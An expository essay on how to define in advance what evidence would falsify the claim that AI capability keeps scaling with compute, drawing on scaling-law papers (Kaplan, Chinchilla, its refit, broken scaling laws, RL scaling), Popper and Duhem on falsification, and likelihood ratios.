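# How to specify in advance what evidence would falsify the claim that AI capability keeps scaling with compute

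## What the claim says and what could refute it

Scaling means improving an AI model by spending more computing power on its training, usually along with more data and a larger network. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) recounts that before 2020 most researchers looked to new designs for progress, and the idea that size alone could greatly improve models was unfashionable. The success of large language models, above all OpenAI's GPT series, made this idea the working assumption of the leading laboratories. Some people expect larger training runs to keep producing more capable systems, while others think the gains have stopped or soon will. Both sides can usually find support in the latest model release, mainly because neither has said what kind of release would count against its view.

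### Compute, loss and the power law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Forethought puts it at about 4 × 10^21 for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so each successor took roughly 70 times as much as the model before it.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text and code. Developers then finetune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. In the November 2026 OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities and the later techniques as ways of drawing them out, though he grants that the line between the two can blur. A compute figure may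 cover pretraining only, reinforcement learning too, or all the experiments a laboratory ran along the way, and these three totals can move in different directions.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts each next piece of text in data that its developers kept out of training. Loss can't reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, several words could sensibly follow "her favourite colour is". The loss that no model could remove is called the loss floor, and nobody knows exactly how high it is.

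A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. For loss it usually has this form:

L = E + A × C^(−k)

Here L is the loss, C is the pretraining compute, E is the loss floor, and A and k are fitted constants. Each time compute grows by a given factor, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by a fixed fraction. This is called a power law, and a plot of the gap against compute with both axes logarithmic is a downward-sloping straight line with steepness k.

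Loss falls slowly as compute grows. OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, which left out the floor, found a k of about 0.05. At that value, doubling compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times as much compute.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Capability scales with compute" can mean at least four things, and evidence against one may not count against the others. Two of them assume a fixed training recipe. The recipe is everything about training except its scale: the architecture, data mixture, optimiser settings and later training stages.

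| Claim | What it asserts | An observation that would refute it | An observation that would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss claim | With the recipe fixed, more training compute lowers loss along the fitted curve | Well-tuned larger runs end above the curve by more than its margin of error | The raw loss flattens as it nears the floor |
| Capability claim | With the recipe fixed, more training compute raises performance on tasks people care about | Across a series of ever larger models, scores stand still on tests that still have room at the top | Scores stop rising on a test where the best models already get nearly everything right |
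| Frontier-trend claim | Over calendar time, the best models improve in step with the compute used to train them | Training compute at the frontier grows tenfold and the best models barely improve, or they improve fast while compute stands still | Progress slows in a year when training compute also barely grew |
| Returns claim | The gain from more training compute is worth what it costs | Larger models earn less extra than they cost extra, after customers have had time to adopt them | Each further gain takes many times more compute than the last |

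On logarithmic axes, a curve of raw loss bends even where the scaling law holds perfectly, unless the floor is subtracted first. In *Leon Lang's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, Lang (2022) asks whether this explains reports of bending scaling laws. The commentator Gwern doubted that it fools specialists, since their fits already include a floor. Another participant answered that the fit might put the floor in the wrong place, which matters for a test because a misplaced floor can create a false bend or hide a real one.

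OpenAI's models became more capable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, but the company's published figures show little difference in their pretraining loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training stages and the move to reasoning models. This doesn't refute the capability claim, because the recipe changed, but it does show that flat loss doesn't establish flat capability. In remarks that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, Pachocki likewise concedes that when a model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, its capability rises drastically but its perplexity doesn't improve at all.

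The frontier-trend claim would fail if capability persistently lagged behind compute or ran ahead of it, but people tend to watch only for the lag. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. GPT-5 was the better model, so capability ran ahead of pretraining compute, even though the release seemed to support headlines that had been announcing the death of scaling since the previous autumn. A long run of such models would count against the claim that capability and compute rise in step, just as a long run of disappointing models would. GPT-5 is only one model, and it might not be an exception if the compute count included reinforcement learning.

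Forethought argues that the scaling laws show poor but predictable scaling by the standards of computer science, where a method whose compute requirement grows as the twentieth power of the desired quality would rarely count as workable. But the same analysis explains why investors might be right to pay. There was a great deal of room to raise spending, and the money a model earns may grow much faster than its technical score, particularly if it can replace a large share of human labour. So we can infer very little about the returns claim from a small k without an estimate of what the improvement is worth.

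### What people mean by "scaling breaks down"

In an entry from late 2024, when press reports of disappointing new models were circulating, Lang complained that people used the phrase "scaling breaks down" for wildly different claims, and listed six of them. In paraphrase, with the claim that each would damage:

- The loss, with the floor subtracted, no longer follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. This contradicts the loss claim.
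- The line stays straight, but performance on actual tasks doesn't improve. This contradicts the capability claim.
- Performance improves, but so slowly that the money would do more good elsewhere. Only the returns claim suffers.
- One of these failures occurs, and synthetic or higher-quality data didn't help either. Here the most obvious repair has already failed.
- Nothing among pretrained models, reasoning models and agents benefits reasonably from more scale. This contradicts the capability claim for every recipe in use at the time, and would soon drag the frontier trend down too.
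- Nothing that developers can scale up in the next two to three years will succeed well enough to motivate the next clusters, at around $100 billion. This is the returns claim again, now with a deadline and a price.

Only the last entry comes close to being a test as it stands. The others lack a date, and most lack an amount.

A user called Lorec accepted the demand for precision and argued that people who say "scaling works" should have to specify what they mean in the same detail, even though it was more convenient on that forum to press only the sceptics. The point is fair, and the thread shows why it matters. Another participant, Noosphere89, stated a thesis, roughly that more compute and data reliably make AI better at economically important work, and ranked Lang's scenarios against it. Under that thesis, a bent loss line was the weakest evidence of the six, although it would directly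 refute the loss claim. A third participant noted that press reports of weak gains at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were compatible with several of the scenarios, so outsiders could not tell which claim the disappointing results undermined.

### What a claim has to forbid

The idea that people should specify what would refute a claim comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) argued that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. For example, Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars seen close to the sun would appear slightly displaced. Astronomers could check this during the eclipse of 1919, and if they had found no displacement, the theory would have been refuted. Alfred Adler's psychology, by contrast, could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who drowns a child and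 a man who dies saving one. Followers of such theories saw confirmations everywhere, which Popper thought was the theories' weakness. He insisted that people agree beforehand which observations would mean that a theory had failed.

Popper counted "it will rain here tomorrow" as empirical because it can turn out false, but not "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow", which can't. A single contrary case contradicts a general law, though no finite list of cases can prove one. A bare claim of existence can be proved by a single case but not refuted by a finite list of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example of "unicorns exist", which no amount of fruitless searching can disprove, since there is always somewhere else to look.

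Much of the scaling dispute involves claims that something will happen eventually, which can't be refuted by its not having happened yet. A disappointing model doesn't refute "a larger model will eventually show new abilities", because a still larger one might show them. Nor does a successful model refute "scaling will eventually hit a wall", because the wall might come later. Either claim becomes testable once it has a limit, such as an amount of compute or a date by which the ability or the wall must appear.

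### Is the scaling hypothesis falsifiable?

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) apply this standard to scaling in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* They argue that one version of the hypothesis is falsifiable but the version people care about is not.

1. The hypothesis has a weak reading, on which loss on held-out data falls as a power law of compute, and a strong reading, on which new cognitive abilities emerge as the loss falls.
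2. The weak reading rules something out. If loss stopped falling as compute grew, or fell in some other pattern, the reading would be false.
3. People take an interest in loss because they believe it tracks ability. Without that link, the failure of the loss law would be of little consequence. So the weak reading is falsifiable but uninteresting.
4. On the strong reading, an emergent ability is one that appears sharply and that nobody could easily have predicted.
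5. A hypothesis that builds in unpredictability can't say which abilities will come, or at what scale. All it leaves researchers to test is the premise that ever larger models may bring new abilities, and no result contradicts that.
6. The strong reading is therefore not falsifiable in its present form.

The inference from falling loss to new abilities rests on what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis. To predict text well, a model must find compact regularities in it, and many researchers believe that those regularities amount to a simulation of whatever produced the text. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin regard this as partly supported. For instance, models trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello form an internal picture of the board that influences the moves they choose. But researchers can't use this finding to predict which ability will appear next.

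OpenAI's own account, two years later, supports the complaint about prediction. Pachocki associates a log-perplexity of about 0.91 with GPT-4's productive use of step-by-step reasoning, and values below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI says it was not at all clear in advance that those abilities would appear at those values. A list compiled after the event is a useful description, but it makes no prediction that could have failed.

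The word "uninteresting" is harder to defend. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves explain, engineers use loss curves from small runs to choose the size and data for large ones. A broken loss law would therefore disrupt the planning of every expensive run, whatever one thinks about cognition. It would also remove the best-measured link in the chain from compute to ability. The third premise establishes only that confirming the loss law isn't enough to confirm anything about capability.

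The more serious reply is that the two readings don't exhaust the options. A believer in scaling can drop the unpredictability and say that performance averaged over many tasks will rise by a stated amount for each tenfold increase in compute. This middle version doesn't name the next ability, but it does forbid a flat average. The measure it needs exists. A capability index gives each model one score, estimated from many benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change falling in April 2024. A series in which one can date an acceleration to the month is a series in which one could have dated a slowdown. (Whether sudden abilities are real or come from the choice of metric is a separate dispute, which averaging mostly sidesteps.)

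The reply works, with two limits. First, Epoch's series tracks capability over time, so it measures the pace of progress and can be related to compute only when paired with a record of compute. Second, doubts about the tests in an index also apply to the index. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point to the IQ scores that journalists had assigned to chatbots, 150 for GPT-4 and 100 for Claude 3. In people, scores on such tests correlate in a pattern that justifies talk of one underlying ability, but the models lacked that pattern, so their scores meant little. A capability index can likewise rise steadily while measuring something nobody wanted to measure. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend using varied metrics and registering hypotheses and analyses before running the experiment, which suits the middle version well.

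### When a prediction fails, what is to blame?

Even when a precise prediction fails, the failure doesn't by itself refute the hypothesis being tested. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that experimenters also rely on theories about the instruments, the materials and much else to derive a prediction, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these other theories is false. His *Physical Theory and Experiment* gives the example of light. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Many took this to refute the particle theory, but Duhem replied that some other assumption might be false, such as the one about how the particles interact with water.

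Suppose a laboratory predicts the loss of a very large run from smaller ones, and the run ends well above the prediction. The scaling law may be wrong, but the miss could also come from worse data, a bug in the code, a badly chosen learning rate, or test text that leaked into the smaller models' training data and made their scores look too good. In Lang's thread, Gwern remarks that a bend in the curve often just means somebody got a setting wrong, since it is much easier to break scaling than to improve it. He may be right, but if believers can explain away every failed prediction this way, no result could refute the claim.

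Excuses of this kind are sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers blamed an unknown planet, calculated where it had to be, and found Neptune in 1846. They also blamed an unknown planet, which they called Vulcan, for a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist, and only Einstein's theory explained the discrepancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses the two cases to show that nobody can tell in advance which assumption will have to be given up. Popper's rule, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, was to allow a rescuing hypothesis only if it yields new predictions that could also fail. The Vulcan hypothesis met this standard because it predicted a planet that astronomers could look for, though they never found it.

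For scaling, this means writing down the acceptable excuses before the run, each with its own check:

- If the data are to blame, small models trained on the same data should fall short of the old curve too.
- If a bug or a bad setting is to blame, a corrected run should return to the curve.
- If the measurement is to blame, older models should also score differently once the test has been repaired.

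The test must limit how many repairs the believer may attempt and set a deadline for them. Repairs are easier to check in small experiments, where researchers can change one part at a time. A frontier run is closer to the situation Duhem described, in which the physicist, like a doctor, must diagnose the problem without taking the patient apart.

The explanations for GPT-5 show both sorts of excuse. One explanation in Transformer was a shortage of chips. Continuing the old pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining compute, which would have occupied around half of OpenAI's processors for three months. This explanation led to a testable prediction. Researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the trend and use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and an estimate of GPT-6's compute can show them wrong. The general assurance that laboratories will find something else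 to scale yields no such prediction. In Lang's thread, a commenter called johnswentworth said that somebody may always think of a new thing to do, but that the question about barriers to scaling was whether doing the same things would keep producing gains.

### Evidence that counts without refuting

Most of the evidence in this dispute will never refute either side. A lukewarm product launch, for example, is compatible with continued scaling but slightly more likely if scaling has stalled. The likelihood ratio measures how much such an observation should count. It is the probability of the observation if scaling has stalled, divided by its probability if scaling continues. A ratio above 1 favours a stall, and a ratio below 1 favours continued scaling. If the ratio is exactly 1, even a dramatic observation is not evidence for either.

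Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flagship model would disappoint reviewers with probability 60% if scaling had stalled and 30% if it hadn't, because launches also go wrong for ordinary reasons. The likelihood ratio is 2, so after a disappointing launch, someone who began at odds of 1 to 4 on a stall (a probability of 20%) should move to 2 to 4 (33%). Now suppose that a well-tuned series of training runs would deviate from the fitted curve with probability 50% after a stall and 1% otherwise. The ratio is 50, so seeing that deviation should move the same person from 1 to 4 to 50 to 4 (93%).

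Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so the launch would have carried the same weight if they had been 6% and 3%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* derives this result in general form. Ratios from independent observations multiply, so three independent disappointing launches would give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If one chip shortage caused all three, they would count for little more than one.

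"If scaling has stalled" might mean that gains have ceased or that they have fallen by a third, and the two readings give different probabilities for the same launch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this sort of hypothesis composite, and some statisticians refuse to assign it a likelihood at all. Sceptics, like proponents, therefore need to give a number, for example that each tenfold increase in compute now brings half the improvement it used to.

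### What every test has to fix

Someone who wants to put the claim at risk has five things to decide, and each can reverse the verdict.

The claim first needs to specify which compute it counts. GPT-5 falls below the trend in pretraining compute, but may not if other compute is included. The choice of capability measure matters as much. Judged by pretraining loss, OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a conclusion that users of those models would have found absurd.

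The claim must also specify what stays constant. The loss and capability claims need a fixed recipe. The frontier-trend claim lets everything vary, so anyone who tests it must decide whether better methods count as a separate cause or as additional "effective compute". The range of compute has to be wide enough for a failure to show. With a k of 0.05, the predicted change from doubling compute is only about 3%, which noise could easily hide, and a success at small scale leaves open what happens at a thousand times the size. Finally, the parties must set a date on which they will look at the result and accept it. Otherwise, either side can reject an unwelcome result and wait for a later model to support its view.

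With all five in place, the loss claim might read as follows, using illustrative figures. As pretraining compute rises from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, with the architecture, data mixture and tuning procedure unchanged, the gap between the loss on a named set of held-out text and a floor estimated from smaller runs will shrink by at least 15%. The laboratory will publish the result by the end of 2027. If the gap shrank by only 9%, that would refute the claim, unless one of the listed excuses passed its check.

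## Controlled scaling experiments

The most direct test of the loss claim is a scaling ladder, a series of models that differ only in scale. Researchers train dozens or hundreds of small models with increasing compute and fit a curve to their final losses. They then extend the curve to a much larger run, record the loss it predicts, do the run and compare the two.

The fit must exclude the large run. A curve with three or five adjustable constants will pass close to almost any smooth set of points, so a good match to the small models proves little. The forecast for the held-out run is a better test because it can fail in either direction. A loss above the forecast means that compute helped less than expected, while a loss below it means that compute helped more or that someone improved the training recipe along the way.

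To keep the recipe fixed, developers have to use the same rule for choosing settings at every model size, though the settings themselves can change. For example, the learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the network during training, and a rate that suits a small model may not suit a large one. Two early studies of language models found different scaling laws largely because they used different rules for choosing such settings.

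### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the OpenAI study behind the exponent of 0.05, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two factors weren't limiting it, and the largest runs showed no sign of deviating from this pattern.

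Unusually, Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their compute law had to fail. In their account of efficient training, the amount of data grew slowly, roughly as the 0.27th power of compute. A separate law gave the lowest loss reachable with a given amount of data. With enough compute, the compute law predicted a loss below that limit, so the laws had to break down at or before the point where the two curves crossed. They put that point at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP of pretraining compute, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of about 1.7.

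That collision depended on the finding that data should grow slowly with compute, which a better experiment soon overturned. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate over the course of a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all its models, so the loss measured partway through a long schedule was higher than a short run with its own schedule would have reached. This made small amounts of data seem less useful than they are. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's team recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times more tokens, while Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times.

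The DeepMind team tested the new rule with one large training run. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as the company's earlier model Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a quarter of the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. If data grows as the square root of compute, the loss can fall almost as fast under Kaplan's data law as the compute law predicts (exponents of about 0.048 and 0.050), and the two laws contradict each other only at far larger amounts of compute. The first published prediction of where scaling would break down was therefore largely the result of a badly chosen training schedule.

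Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula that most later work has used:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the pretraining loss.
- E is the loss floor.
- N is the number of parameters. A/N^a is the extra loss because a network of that size can't represent everything in the text.
- D is the number of training tokens. B/D^b is the extra loss because training stops after a limited amount of text.
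- A, B, a and b are fitted constants. The exponents a and b determine how quickly the two shortfalls shrink.

Pretraining compute is approximately C ≈ 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a developer raises N but not D, the data term in the loss formula doesn't change, and the loss levels off no matter how much compute is used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such training data-limited, and calls training a small network on plenty of text capacity-limited. The formula predicts a plateau in either case, so a fair test has to scale both N and D.

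### One result, two verdicts

Hoffmann's published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, compute equals 120 × N², so 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters on 1.83 trillion tokens. The loss is then 1.69 + 0.0763 (the size term) + 0.1515 (the data term), or about 1.918.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this fit. Without the original data, they recovered 240 of the runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. They traced the disagreement with the 2022 paper to two mistakes. The paper had rounded its constants, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also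 stopped before it reached the best answer, because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The DeepMind researchers confirmed this second mistake, which also explained why their confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The constants give these losses at 20 tokens per parameter:

| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Hoffmann, as published | Hoffmann, unrounded | Refit by Besiroglu |
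|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.918 | 1.903 | 1.960 |
| 10^25 | 1.851 | 1.841 | 1.912 |
| 10^26 | 1.804 | 1.797 | 1.880 |

All three columns extrapolate the fits thousands of times beyond the training runs used to make them, and losses on other text aren't comparable, so the figures illustrate the method and don't forecast any actual model.

Suppose a laboratory increases training compute from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and its loss falls by 0.032. The refit predicts exactly this drop, but the published constants predict a drop of 0.047. A commentator who relied on the 2022 paper could announce a slowdown, because a third of the expected gain is missing. If the loss fell by 0.047 instead, someone using the refit could report that scaling was faster than expected, because the drop would be almost 50% larger than predicted.

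Measuring the gain as a percentage of the gap to the floor doesn't help, because the fits disagree about the floor too. A fall from 1.912 to 1.880 closes 34% of the gap if the floor is 1.817, but only 14% if it is 1.69. A claim about the percentage therefore has to include a value for the floor. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for theirs, which is about as large as the fall itself.

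The apparent size of a shortfall also depends on the unit. A loss of 1.880 at 10^26 FLOP is only 4% above the value calculated from the published constants. But by those constants, 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP should have been enough to reach that loss, so the same shortfall measured in compute is a factor of about 30.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that careful fitting often doesn't remove the ambiguity. They ran the standard fitting procedure on four published ladders, then searched for other sets of constants that matched the data at least as well but disagreed most at 300 times the largest training run. The compute needed for a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Some of this disagreement came from fits that had 2% to 180% more fitting error than the best possible fit. But in a synthetic example, two fits that were both within 1% of the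 best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

Their remedy is to forecast a range. The method divides the space of possible constants into boxes and calculates the smallest error that any fit in each box could have. It discards the boxes where this error is too far above that of the best fit found so far, then splits the rest and repeats. The remaining fits give the highest and lowest predicted loss for the large run. This suits a falsification test because a result outside the range contradicts every good fit, not just the one the software returned. The range does not include ordinary variation between training runs, so the test needs a further margin for that.

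### Forecasts made before the result

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a well-known early forecast of a frontier model's final loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without looking at partial results, OpenAI predicted the loss by fitting a power law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of training. GPT-4's final loss appears to fall on the fitted curve, but readers can only judge this from a chart because the report gives no numerical error. The chart shows compute as a fraction of GPT-4's because OpenAI did not disclose the training compute.

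OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one shown in the published chart. Forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

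The hardest problems were omitted because small models solve them too rarely for anyone to estimate a success rate and extrapolate from it. The method therefore worked on problems that small models could already solve occasionally, but people who argue about scaling mostly want to know about the problems that small models almost never solve. The same report includes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models had become less accurate as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extending the trend would have greatly underestimated its accuracy.

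More recent forecasts are easier to check. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) describes how the Marin team announced a predicted loss of 2.252 before launching a run of 10^23 FLOP. The model had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active for any one token. The final loss was lower than predicted, which counts against a stall, but without a margin of error readers can't tell whether the curve was right or too pessimistic. If the team had also announced a lower limit, the run would have tested for both a stall and an overly pessimistic curve.

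A second Marin ladder, called Delphi, shows how much the forecasting method matters. Its 81 small runs share one recipe and range from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Seven further runs go up to 10^23 FLOP, 333 times the largest of the small ones. According to *Meta Models* (2026), Hoffmann's formula, fitted to the small runs, missed the losses of the seven large ones by 0.149 on average. The Delphi team's own earlier forecast missed by 0.018. A statistical model trained to correct the formula's errors missed by 0.009 on average, though by 0.032 at the largest size. By Hoffmann's published constants, going from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.13, so the plain formula's error was about as large as the effect of ten times the compute, although the comparison is rough because the test text differs. A judge using the plain formula would therefore have found a much larger deviation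 than one using the team's forecast, even though the models were the same.

Part of the problem may be the formula itself, which treats the shortfalls from model size and data as independent. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a revised version on several collections of runs. On one collection, when the fit used only a restricted subset of runs, the original formula's error on the most distant held-out runs was about six times that of the revised one (9.82 against 1.57). When the fit used the full collection, the errors were nearly equal (2.46 against 2.32). Whoever designs the test should therefore name the formula in advance and spread the small runs widely over model sizes and amounts of data.

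### When the line bends

Suppose that a large run ends above the whole range of good forecasts. The law may really have changed at that scale. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, give such changes a mathematical form. With a single break, and in the notation used for a simple power law, it is:

L = E + A × C^(−k) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−m × f)

The break happens around compute level d. Well below d, the last factor is close to 1 and the gap to the floor falls with steepness k. Well above d, the gap falls with steepness k + m, so the decline slows if m is negative and accelerates if m is positive. The constant f determines how abrupt the change is, with small values giving a sharp corner. Each additional break requires another factor of the same kind.

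In extrapolation tests, the broken neural scaling law was the most accurate of five functional forms on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. But Caballero and colleagues point out that with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve. If proponents of scaling can add a break after each failed prediction, no result can falsify their claim, so the forecast has to specify the number of breaks in advance.

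They also found a limit to how far any ladder can be extrapolated. In their example, a small network learns to add four-digit numbers, and its error starts to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a noise-free simulation, they needed points up to 415. Nobody can foresee a sufficiently sharp break that lies well beyond the fitted runs. A ladder that passes at 10^23 FLOP is therefore good evidence about 10^24 and much weaker evidence about 10^26.

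Some curvature is compatible with continued scaling. At 20 tokens per parameter, Hoffmann's formula is the sum of two power laws in compute, with exponents of 0.17 and 0.14, so even results that fit it exactly would form a slightly curved line. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also needed a sum of two power laws to describe its loss curves. Hoffmann and colleagues got different slopes when they fitted straight lines to the first, middle and last third of their best runs, so a test that treats any departure from a straight line as failure would have rejected scaling in 2022.

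Three other causes can imitate a real break, and each leaves a different trace.

**Poor tuning** can make a large run miss its predicted loss even when the scaling law holds. Researchers can check for this by varying the suspect setting at several model sizes while holding compute fixed. If the loss has a clear minimum and the large run's setting is far from it, tuning is a plausible cause. Hoffmann's team tested the learning-rate schedule this way and found that a schedule more than 25% too long for the run made the loss noticeably worse. If the break from the scaling law is real, retuning will close little of the gap between the measured and predicted loss.

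Repeated data makes D misleading, because the formula counts every token as new. Hoffmann's fit used runs that saw less than one full pass through the data, and for such runs the training loss is a reasonable estimate of the loss on unseen text. Once a model sees the same pages several times, it can memorise them, and its training loss falls while the held-out loss lags or even rises. A widening gap between the two points to repetition. Training two smaller models with the same compute, one on repeated text and one on fresh text, settles whether repetition is the cause. If the model trained on fresh text stays on the curve, the cause is a shortage of data. That would still be a problem for anyone who has no more text, but it is a different claim from a failure of scaling with compute.

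**The loss floor** is the hardest of the three to rule out, because its estimated height depends on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 training runs on program code. One implied a floor of about 0.22 and the other a floor of zero, yet their average errors were 1.03% and 0.82%. If the large run levels off near 0.22, that is the floor under the first formula but a break under the second. Testing on several kinds of text can help. Code, news and fiction have different floors, so a model should approach them at different amounts of compute. If the curves all bend at the same amount, the floor is an unlikely explanation.

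### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

Everything so far concerns pretraining. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually track the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, built this into their formula, an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

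R = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^s)

R is the pass rate on held-out problems, R0 is the rate at the start, and Rmax is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited training. C is the reinforcement learning compute only, measured in GPU-hours. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and s sets the steepness of the curve.

The ScaleRL researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly for training an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL, fitted a curve to the test results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run, and extended it to 100,000. The results from the second half of the run followed the forecast closely. So did a larger model's results when they fitted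 the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. Based on three repeated runs, they estimated the margin of error on the curve's ceiling at ±0.02.

These forecasts reach only two or three times beyond the fitted data, whereas OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 reached 10,000 times. Two or three times is a small step by industry standards. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

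A built-in ceiling also changes which results would falsify the curve. Take s = 2, close to the value found for the full recipe. The model has made 80% of its gain at twice Cmid, 94% at four times and 98.5% at eight times. If the total gain is 0.3, the last of these doublings adds about 0.013 to the pass rate, which is less than the margin of error. A flat result there would therefore fit the curve. A pass rate that flattened early, well below the predicted ceiling, would contradict it, as would one that kept rising well past the ceiling.

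The capability claim needs rewording for the same reason. Read literally, "more compute raises performance with the recipe fixed" must eventually fail for a single model on a fixed set of problems. A believer can claim instead that gains continue up to a stated amount of compute, or that the ceiling rises with model size. The second version has some support, since the larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. But ceilings also move for reasons unrelated to scale. In one early recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A plateau may therefore reflect a flaw in the recipe, so anyone who cites a plateau as evidence against scaling should show that it remains after such flaws are fixed.

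A later paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), finds that the plateau usually appears only in a late stage that few researchers can afford to reach. Before then, a simpler law, in which the pass rate rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute, fits about as well as the sigmoid. Both laws explained more than 99% of the variation on average in the fitted range. Both forecast reliably up to twice the compute in mathematics, with more scatter in coding and planning. Beyond that, only the sigmoid predicts a plateau. A plateau would therefore refute the simpler law and confirm the sigmoid, so two people could draw opposite conclusions from the same data unless they chose between the laws before extending the run.

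### From the ladder to the frontier

A good ladder is the best available test of the loss claim because it keeps the training recipe fixed and produces a forecast with a margin, but it only partly tests the capability claim. Chinchilla's exam results and OpenAI's HumanEval forecast suggest that lower loss improves performance on some tasks, though predicting task scores from loss has its own problems. Reinforcement learning ladders directly measure success on held-out problems, but these come from the same collection as the training material. In the ScaleRL experiments, runs with small batches (fewer problems per training step) kept improving on the held-out problems after their scores on outside benchmarks had stagnated. A forecast of the held-out pass rate could therefore have been accurate even if the ability people cared about had stopped improving.

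The other limitation is access. The largest Marin runs used 10^23 FLOP, about a two-hundredth of Forethought's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Companies that train frontier models have their own ladders but keep most of them private. They could make the results testable without revealing their training recipes by registering a forecast with upper and lower limits before the run, stating how many times larger the run is than the largest one in the fit, and publishing the forecast error afterwards. The GPT-4 report stated how much larger the run was and showed the result on a chart, but it gave neither the limits nor a figure for the error.
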